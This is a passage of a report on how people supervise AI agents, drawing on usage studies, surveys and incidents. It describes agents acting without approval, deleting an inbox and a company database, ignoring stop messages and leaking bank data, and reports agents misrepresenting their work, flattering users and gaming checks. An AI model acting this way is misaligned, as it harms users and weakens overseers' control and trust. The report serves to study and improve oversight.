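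The broader a rule is, the more protection it removes. A rule that allows one code-formatting program removes little. A rule that allows any command beginning with `python` lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes a folder or uploads it to a website, even though the rule looks almost as narrow. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules like the Python one, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all command-line users or only of those who wrote a rule. Nearly half of users have given the agent almost unlimited permission if the percentages cover all command-line users, and about a quarter have if they cover only those who wrote a rule.

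People who build these systems also give them broad permissions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

Copilot Cowork's "Don't ask again" expires when the conversation ends, so permissions can't pile up over months as these rules do. A permission could still cover more than the user intended, because the program applies it to every action that fits the description. Someone who grants permission to "share files" while thinking of colleagues may not realize that it also covers a link that anyone can open.

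The missing prompts also make products harder to compare. A product that asks for approval of every action will record a high approval rate because most of its prompts are trivial. If users write rules to allow the trivial actions, the remaining prompts should be riskier and the approval rate should fall. Claude Code's approval rate rose while more users were writing rules, which is mildly worrying, though a better model or a change in which users were counted could explain the rise.

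### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People who switch off approval prompts may still be watching the agent. The main evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study based on millions of interactions. It divides each session into turns, which begin when the agent starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

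Among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

#### The case for better-aimed supervision

Anthropic concludes that users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting, and they may be better at judging when to do so. Their interruption rate did not fall, as it should have if they had simply stopped paying attention.

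In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which fits this account. The length of the turns fits it too. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch, though watching a 40-minute office task would be harder.

#### The case for withdrawal

The same two trends could appear even if many people had stopped supervising. A user who sees no prompts can object during a turn only by interrupting it, so some objections that would once have counted as rejected prompts now count as interruptions. This may explain part of the rise from 5% to 9%.

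Averages can also hide differences between users. Suppose 40% of experienced users' sessions run with automatic approval and nobody interrupts them. If people interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60% of sessions, and turns are spread evenly across sessions, the overall rate is still 9%. Anthropic's published comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't give the interruption rate for automatically approved sessions alone.

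Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by a model. In another 17%, they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed what they wanted. None of these groups is specifically for stopping a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have done so. Among the developers surveyed, 65% said they had intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

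The trends have other possible explanations. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day and probably differed from the average newcomer from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings pushed new users towards approving each action.

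Two further findings suggest that people are withdrawing from oversight. In the survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they didn't compensate with more safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents kept or checked a log of what the agent had done. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, which makes it hard to watch each agent closely.

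The records fit a mixture of the two readings. Some experienced users clearly remain involved, since they still interrupt the agent. The study doesn't measure the stronger claim that these interruptions are "better-aimed", meaning that an interruption is more likely to stop a bad action than a refusal at a prompt was. A director who stops the agent to ask for a shorter summary raises the interruption rate as much as one who stops the email to the wrong Dana Reyes.

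#### Corrections after the agent has finished

Most objections in Baumann and colleagues' data came after a turn had ended. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They responded to about 46% of turns with a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work. A model assigned these labels and will have made some errors, but hardly enough to account for such a large difference.

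Interruption rates alone therefore understate how much people supervise. They also reflect a habit of correcting the agent after it acts, which suits programming because a person can usually fix the code before anyone else uses it. The same habit would work for the refund formula, since the director could object to the total and the agent could recalculate it. It would not work for the email, which would already have been sent.

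### How often the agent stops to ask

Agents also stop on their own. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. The most common reasons for stopping, again as categorized by a model, are listed below.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
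|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

A question about whether refunded orders count as sales would belong in the third row. Only about one in nine stops is a request for confirmation before an action, which is the kind that could save the email.

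Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. They were surprised that this was so far below Anthropic's result, and they don't settle why. Their programmers were early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions studied came from the toolmaker's own project. The two studies may also have counted questions differently, since an agent can use a special question box or end its reply with a question.

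The disagreement matters for any product that relies on the agent to ask for approval, because users can't assume it will ask often. Even the higher figures don't show that it asks at the right times. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions and miss necessary ones.

### Harm in manually and automatically approved sessions

How often people approve or interrupt an agent's actions matters less than whether the controls prevent harm. Anthropic's August article has the only large comparison of this in real use. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

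Anthropic found a harmful action of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of sessions under automatic review. A severity of 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

People's own choices and their companies' settings determined whether each session used manual or automatic approval. Anthropic did not assign sessions at random, so the two groups may have differed in their users and work. For example, a programmer about to change a live database may choose manual approval because the work is dangerous, and dangerous work produces more serious harm under any kind of review. Automatic mode also became available to all users only on 10 July, so those who had it in May and June were an early group.

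The percentages are also hard to compare because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind. Suppose there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automatic ones. If the safety systems flagged 1% of the manual sessions, 6.3% of those 100 would be about six harmful sessions. If they flagged 3% of the automatic sessions, 2.4% of those 300 would be about seven. Automatic review would then have a lower rate of harm among flagged sessions but let through slightly more harm overall. These flagging rates are invented, and the real ones could just as well make automatic review's advantage larger.

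It is also unclear how much human review the manual sessions involved. A user in manual mode may have had a rule allowing every `python` command, in which case the harmful action could have run without a prompt. Automatic mode does not apply such broad rules. Some of the difference between the two modes may therefore come from comparing an automated check with no check, rather than with human review.

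Finally, a model judged whether the user had asked for the action. The automated reviewer is known to mistake vague consent for permission, and a grader with the same weakness would miss some of the harm the reviewer let through.

The comparison does agree with the planted-command experiment, which tested people and the automated reviewer on the same commands, all known to be dangerous. Together, the two results make it hard to argue that ordinary manual approval in Claude Code was safer than automatic review. The ratio of 6.3 to 2.4 is much less reliable than that conclusion, and it shouldn't be used to estimate how much harm automatic review prevents.

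Baumann and colleagues' records also suggest that active users aren't necessarily effective ones. They ran an automatic scanner over the code that programmers had accepted. It found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines where the agent had written at least 99% of the code, compared with 0.15 where person and agent had shared the writing. Users objected to the agent's work about equally often in both cases. The projects may have differed in other ways, but how often users objected didn't indicate how secure the code was.

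### What the makers of office agents have published

No approval, rejection or interruption rates for any office agent appear to be public. The companies that make these agents have published figures on how many people use them and for what.

Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) uses a week of Copilot Cowork records from July. Analysis made up 49% of tasks when Microsoft counted requests that combine several steps, such as analyzing data and drafting an email to explain it. Microsoft evidently keeps detailed records of what people delegate, but the article gives no figures for how often they press "Send", "Cancel" or "Don't ask again".

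Office work is a substantial and growing part of agent use. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported in June that knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex's more than 5 million weekly users and were increasing more than three times as fast as developers. Johnston and colleagues count editing documents, analyzing spreadsheets and coordinating communication as office work. *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* (The Decoder) puts software development at only 8.7% of activity in Anthropic's office agent.

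The closest figure for office work comes from Anthropic's February study, which also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of these actions, and business fields such as sales and finance for no more than a few percent each. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions. Anthropic calls this an upper bound because the classifying model sometimes detected a person where there was none. Involvement was less common for complex goals (67%) than for the simplest (87%), which suggests that people supervise agents less closely when there is more to check. Anthropic gives no separate figure for office tasks.

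The coding figures would probably be different for office work, though how different is hard to say. Anthropic notes that software development is unusually easy to supervise. Where checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it, Anthropic expects the shift from approving actions to monitoring them to be slower or to take another form. Office workers may also see far fewer approval prompts than programmers, which would give them less reason to turn the prompts off.

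The mix of actions also differs. Only 0.8% of the actions in the February study appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, which is Anthropic's example. An approval rate averaged over such records is therefore based almost entirely on actions that somebody could still undo. In the sales report, the four emails may be a tenth of everything the agent does, and a 97% approval rate overall would not show whether the director had read the addresses on those four.

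## Interviews, user reports and incidents

Usage records show what people clicked but not why, and they leave out errors that people found later on their own. Interviews, complaints and news reports provide some of this missing information. They come from people who agreed to talk or had something to complain about, so they are better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it does.

### Why developers rarely watch their agents

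Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found that they mostly supervised the agent before and after it ran. Most never chose to look at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the rest only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and Passi suspect this is because the developers split their work into small pieces, which the agent finished so quickly that there was little to watch. That explanation wouldn't apply to a director who hands over a whole monthly report at once.

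The developers who noticed trouble during a run usually relied on indirect clues, such as the agent taking unusually long. Correcting the agent midway often failed. One developer found that the agent didn't recover even when given the right information, so they would stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Restarting works for code, but a director who stops the sales report after two of the four emails have gone out can't simply start again, because the first two managers would get a second report.

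Reviewing finished work was the most discussed form of oversight. It was tiring because the agents wrote so much code, and because each correction could change other parts of it and require another full review. The developers therefore relied on four shortcuts, which would work even less well for the sales report.

| Developers' shortcut | In the sales report |
|---|---|
| Check the plan and assume the agent followed it | "Email the regional managers" looks right whichever Dana Reyes the agent picks |
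| Accept the code if it passes its tests | There are no tests |
| Skim the result and the agent's explanation | $620,000 looks like any other total |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | A new director who doesn't know the refund rule accepts the formula |

The last shortcut leads people to check agents' work least in the areas they know least about. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed, but both agents could easily make the same mistake, such as counting refunded orders.

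Developers reviewed some work much more closely. One, working on a large shared system, read and approved every line because colleagues relied on the developer's knowledge of the code when making decisions in meetings. Another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. A director who has to defend the northern total at a sales meeting has a similar reason to check the agent's work carefully.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, and all 17 used agents regularly. The researchers asked the interviewees what they did, but did not observe them doing it.

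### Students who wanted a prompt before the email

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science students to complete five everyday tasks using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, write files and send messages from the user's own computer. In one task, the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor. In the other four, it found a tuition deadline, compared internship offers, planned a schedule and picked the right file for an assignment. The students rated each task from 1 to 5.

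| Average rating | Email | Range for the other four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the agent to ask before acting | 4.65 | 2.40–2.85 |
| Trust | 3.10 | 3.80–3.95 |
| Supervision required | 2.60 | 2.05–2.35 |
| Success | 3.70 | 4.30–4.80 |

All 20 students called the missing confirmation step the riskiest part of the email task, although the task was to send the email. One had told the agent to send it but still expected to review it first, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." Ratings for supervision didn't differ significantly between tasks, so the students seem to have wanted one prompt before the email was sent rather than more supervision.

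The students felt differently about files. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file, but they were mostly bothered that it hadn't told them. Their wish to be asked for approval on that task averaged only 2.55. An agent built to these preferences would ask before emailing the sales report but only mention the new sheet in the workbook, so it wouldn't ask the director to approve the refund formula.

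Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction *delegation regret*, meaning regret that the agent acted without authorization even though it did the work well. But the email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been with the email itself. All the students did the tasks in the same order, and only one task involved contacting another person, so the study can't show which feature of the email made them want a prompt.

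The study also measured what students wanted, but not how they would respond to an approval prompt. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers received such prompts and approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

### What a person needs before a pause button helps

The title of *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) refers to the belief that putting a person in the loop is enough. Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene in time only if they already know what the agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. In their experience, makers of agents focus on the intervention itself, partly because it is easier to add a confirmation prompt than to design a usable account of the agent's work.

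Their evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and would have passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by examining how the agent reached its answer.

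A sales report can be right by accident in the same way. If the northern region had no refunds in October, the faulty formula would have given the correct total that month. A director who checked only the total would have had good reason to trust the formula and been less likely to look at it in November.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a simple plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposition, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A plot like this might be a useful view of an agent's work, because checking it takes a few seconds and doesn't require reading any code.

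For the sales report, the agent could show three numbers for each region: gross sales, refunds subtracted and net sales. A director who knows that the North had refunds in November would notice "Refunds subtracted: $0" much more easily than a missing condition in a formula.

Such checks can still miss small errors. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting the numbering can shift every label by one frame of the video, and the plot will still look plausible. In a spreadsheet, pasting a column one row too low could attach each amount to the wrong order without changing the total.

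The laboratory's team knew the right method for each task and was looking for failures, which most office workers don't do. It also reviewed the runs afterwards instead of watching them live. The fieldwork therefore helps explain what a person has to see to intervene, but it can't show whether someone would see it in time to stop an email from being sent.

### Complaints from thousands of users

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, gathered 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI agents and coding tools. The title comes from a Reddit user who had to babysit most of an agent's actions and found that this took several times longer than doing the work alone. The researchers listed the failures described in a sample of the posts, then used a language model to search the full set for those failures.

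They counted only problems with how an agent carried out a task, such as acting without permission or reporting work it hadn't done, and left out cases in which the agent wasn't capable of the task. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted these failures into 23 categories and seven groups. The examples from the sales report in the table are invented.

| Group | Share of failures | What it could look like in the sales report |
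|---|---|---|
| Running too long, wasting resources or stopping early | 29.0% | The agent recalculates the same totals for an hour |
| Departing from instructions or the expected plan | 26.8% | It counts refunded orders after the director said not to |
| Misrepresenting its work, tools or sources | 17.3% | It reports four emails but sent three |
| Misjudging the limits of its authority | 15.7% | It sends the report when the director asked for a draft |
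| Poor social conduct, such as false confidence or flattery | 6.8% | It calls an unchecked total certain |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | It sends the figures to a customer |
| Meeting a target while missing its purpose | 1.9% | It deletes the orders that make a check fail |

In 11.5% of the failures, the agent departed from an expected course of action, often a plan the user had approved. This is a problem for developers who check the plan and assume the agent followed it.

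Complaints that an agent took a serious step without asking outnumbered complaints about needless questions by 276 to 81. This doesn't mean that agents ask too rarely, because users annoyed by prompts can turn them off and have little reason to post about them, while users who lose files can't fix the problem by changing a setting.

The total can't be turned into a failure rate either. About 2.7% of the posts described a failure, but people post about agents for many reasons and don't report every task that goes well. The model also missed about a third of the failures in a sample the researchers labeled by hand, though the failures it flagged were usually real.

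#### What experienced users remember

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, nearly half of them software engineers. They gave each participant short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 failures and asked whether the participant had encountered each failure, how serious it was and how easy it was to notice.

The results suggest that people often fail to recall failures they have experienced unless prompted. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure of the relevant kind, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the scenarios, at least one person recognized each category from experience. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had practically no correlation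 with how many of the surveyed users had experienced it.

Participants rated the failures they considered hardest to notice as the most serious. These included getting around a security control and taking a major step without asking. If such failures really are hard to notice, some of those who reported never having experienced one may have missed it.

Participants who had experienced a failure considered it less serious than those who had only imagined it, and were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned to cope, or the result may reflect who was surveyed, since the survey recruited frequent users and was unlikely to include people who gave up on agents after a bad experience.

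People who had only imagined a failure more often proposed restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one tended to prefer changing their instructions or checking more by hand. Changing the instructions is quick, but it depends on the model following them.

#### Approving changes to the terms

Mittal and colleagues propose that users supervise the terms of the delegation (what they expect of the agent and how it should do the task) instead of approving individual actions. Before the work starts, the agent would show how it understood the request, perhaps with a trial run. During the work, the screen would group actions by goal and alert the user when the terms are changing. Afterwards, the user would get evidence recorded by the system, such as screenshots or a short video, instead of only the agent's report.

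For the sales report, the terms might be "November sales, net of refunds, to four managers inside the company". The agent could then format cells and write formulas without asking, but an email to a customer's address would break the terms and trigger an alert. The director would get far fewer prompts, each with a reason to look closely.

The proposal has two weak points. If the director forgets to mention refunds and the trial run doesn't reveal the omission, a formula that includes them won't break any term. Something also has to detect when the terms change. A program can compare an address with a list, but if the model has to judge whether it is still doing what the director meant, the alert is another model-initiated control. Mittal and colleagues haven't built or tested such an interface.

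### A deleted inbox, step by step

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that was sorting her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and screenshots, which show the sequence of events.

Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which quotes TechCrunch, this earned her trust. She then used it on her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to."

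The real inbox was far larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software condenses the earlier part, a process called *compaction*. Yue believes her instruction was lost during compaction. Nobody seems to have published a technical investigation that confirms this, but it would explain why the agent obeyed in the test and not afterwards.

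The agent began moving old emails to the trash in bulk. At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, told it to stop, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and stopped it there.

| Control | What it relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to wait for permission | The model remembering and obeying it | The agent started deleting |
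| Stop messages from the phone | The agent reading and obeying them | The agent kept deleting |
| Stopping the agent at the computer | Access to the computer | The deletion ended |

The instruction relied on model-initiated approval, and the messages were also requests to the model, although they must have felt like a stop button to Yue. The screenshots don't show whether the messages were queued or the model read them and continued. Only the control at the computer worked without depending on the model's response.

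Reid and colleagues say the agent deleted all of Yue's emails. But one command in the screenshots covered only emails older than 15 February that weren't on a list of emails to keep, and Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that the agent "nearly" wiped out the inbox. The commands moved emails to the trash, so she may have been able to recover many of them.

Yue noticed the problem in time to save some of her email, but she lacked a quick way to stop the agent, which the timing condition for interruptions also requires. A working stop button on her phone could have ended the deletion at 6:01.

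Human monitoring can be too slow to stop an agent. *AI agents behaving badly*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes how a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a car rental software company, in nine seconds. The founder was monitoring the agent but could not stop it. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands.

It would have been safer to let Yue's agent read emails but not delete them, since she had asked only for suggestions. Software-enforced approval for deletions would also have worked, because the program would still have paused after the model lost the instruction. The incident is a reason for offices not to rely on a successful short trial. An agent might follow "ask me before emailing anyone outside the company" in a five-minute task but lose the instruction during a 40-minute one.

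### Bank balances in a company chat

Shane Mac, the chief executive of a technology startup, used two agents built with Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. One, named "Personal CFO", could read his bank accounts but not move money. The other, "Chief of Staff", was connected to his company's Slack, a workplace chat program. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* reports that he had been using a personal agent without problems since August 2026 when an employee sent him a screenshot showing his account balances, house-building costs and recurring bills in a company channel.

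Mac's AI agent posted a "monthly financial audit" under his name, according to *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026). When Mac confronted the agent, it replied that it would check the channel and delete the post if it was still there. By then, other executives had been able to read the post for about two hours, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, which draws on a report by the technology site t3n.

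The explanations differ. In Mint's account, the agent confused chat groups with similar names, and Mac wrote that it had handled an ambiguous instruction badly. Heute reports that the finance agent had no access to Slack but could communicate with the agent that did, and that this second agent took the title "CFO" as a reason to post in the executives' channel. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to the agents sharing one cloud computer. All of these explanations could be true, but no published log shows which are.

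If Heute's account is right, each agent's permissions looked reasonable separately. Mac had limited the finance agent to reading his accounts, which protected his money but didn't limit where the information could go. A person reviewing the two lists of permissions would have had to notice that together they let bank data reach Slack.

When Grok Bot launched in August, xAI promised in *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) that the agents would "only come back when something needs your approval." Mac learned about the post from an employee, so it apparently had not triggered an approval request. Whether a prompt would have helped depends on its timing and content.

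| Possible prompt | Would it have shown the wrong destination? |
|---|---|
| Before the agent reads the bank accounts | No; Mac wanted it to read them |
| Before one agent passes the report to the other | Yes, if it says that the second agent is connected to the company's Slack |
| Before posting, with only the name of the chat | Perhaps not, if another chat has a similar name |
| Before posting, with the company's name, the members and the text | Yes |

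The third prompt has the same weakness as an email preview that shows only "Dana Reyes". Even the last prompt works only if it appears. If Mac had already given "Chief of Staff" standing permission to post in Slack, his bank balances could have gone out under a permission meant for meeting notes. A rule that kept his personal data away from the work agent would not have depended on him reading anything. After the incident, he disconnected the agents from his personal accounts.

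### A post that nobody approved at Meta

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an internal agent to analyze a colleague's technical question. The Information reports that the agent posted its answer in the company's discussion forum, and according to Futurism, the engineer hadn't approved the post. Another employee followed the advice, which was inaccurate, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they weren't authorized to view.

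A prompt before posting would have alerted the engineer that the answer was about to go to the forum, but not that the advice was wrong, so an engineer happy to share the answer might well have approved it. The last chance to prevent the harm came when the second employee read the advice. Meta's spokesperson stressed that this person knew a bot had written it and that further checks would have avoided the incident. But people often assume that somebody has already checked what a colleague posts.

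### Errors that people caught or undid

People do catch agents' errors, but these cases seldom make the news. One case reported in Mint closely resembles the mix-up over Dana Reyes. Shalini Dinesh had an agent organize her son's birthday party, including the list of replies. Two of the invited children had the same first name, and the agent merged them into one guest. Dinesh checked the list and corrected it. She knew the children, and the list was short enough that a missing guest was easy to spot. She also checked it before the party, when a correction could still help.

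Another user in the same article, Annica Benning, had mixed results. Her agent booked a restaurant for an evening when she already had plans. After it told her about the booking, she had it cancel and ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a person. She avoided the fee only because the restaurant agreed.

The agent also bought a bikini after sending her an approval link that she says she never used. She believes the approval step covered credit cards but not the store credit used for this order. If so, the control failed even though software enforced it, because its designers had tied it to one payment method rather than to all purchases.

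Two users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues reported successfully stopping an agent or discarding its work. One stopped an agent that was making a larger change than needed and left the result out of the project. The other compared the files before and after the agent's edits, discarded all the edits and redid the small fix by hand. Both were working on code that nobody else was using yet, and both rated the failure as minor. The controls worked partly because the agents' changes were still easy to reject.

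There appears to be no well-documented office case in which a person read an approval prompt, recognized a harmful action and refused it. Such refusals may not be rare, though, because someone who notices a problem and clicks "Cancel" has no incident to report and probably forgets about it by the next day.

For the same reason, these cases can't show how often supervision works. Benning estimates that her agent functions perfectly 90% of the time, but she didn't keep count, and Mac had used his for weeks before the leak. Mittal and colleagues suggest giving users a quick way to flag unexpected behavior when it happens. If an office also recorded the errors people caught and the total number of tasks, its data would include the near misses that news reports omit and people forget.
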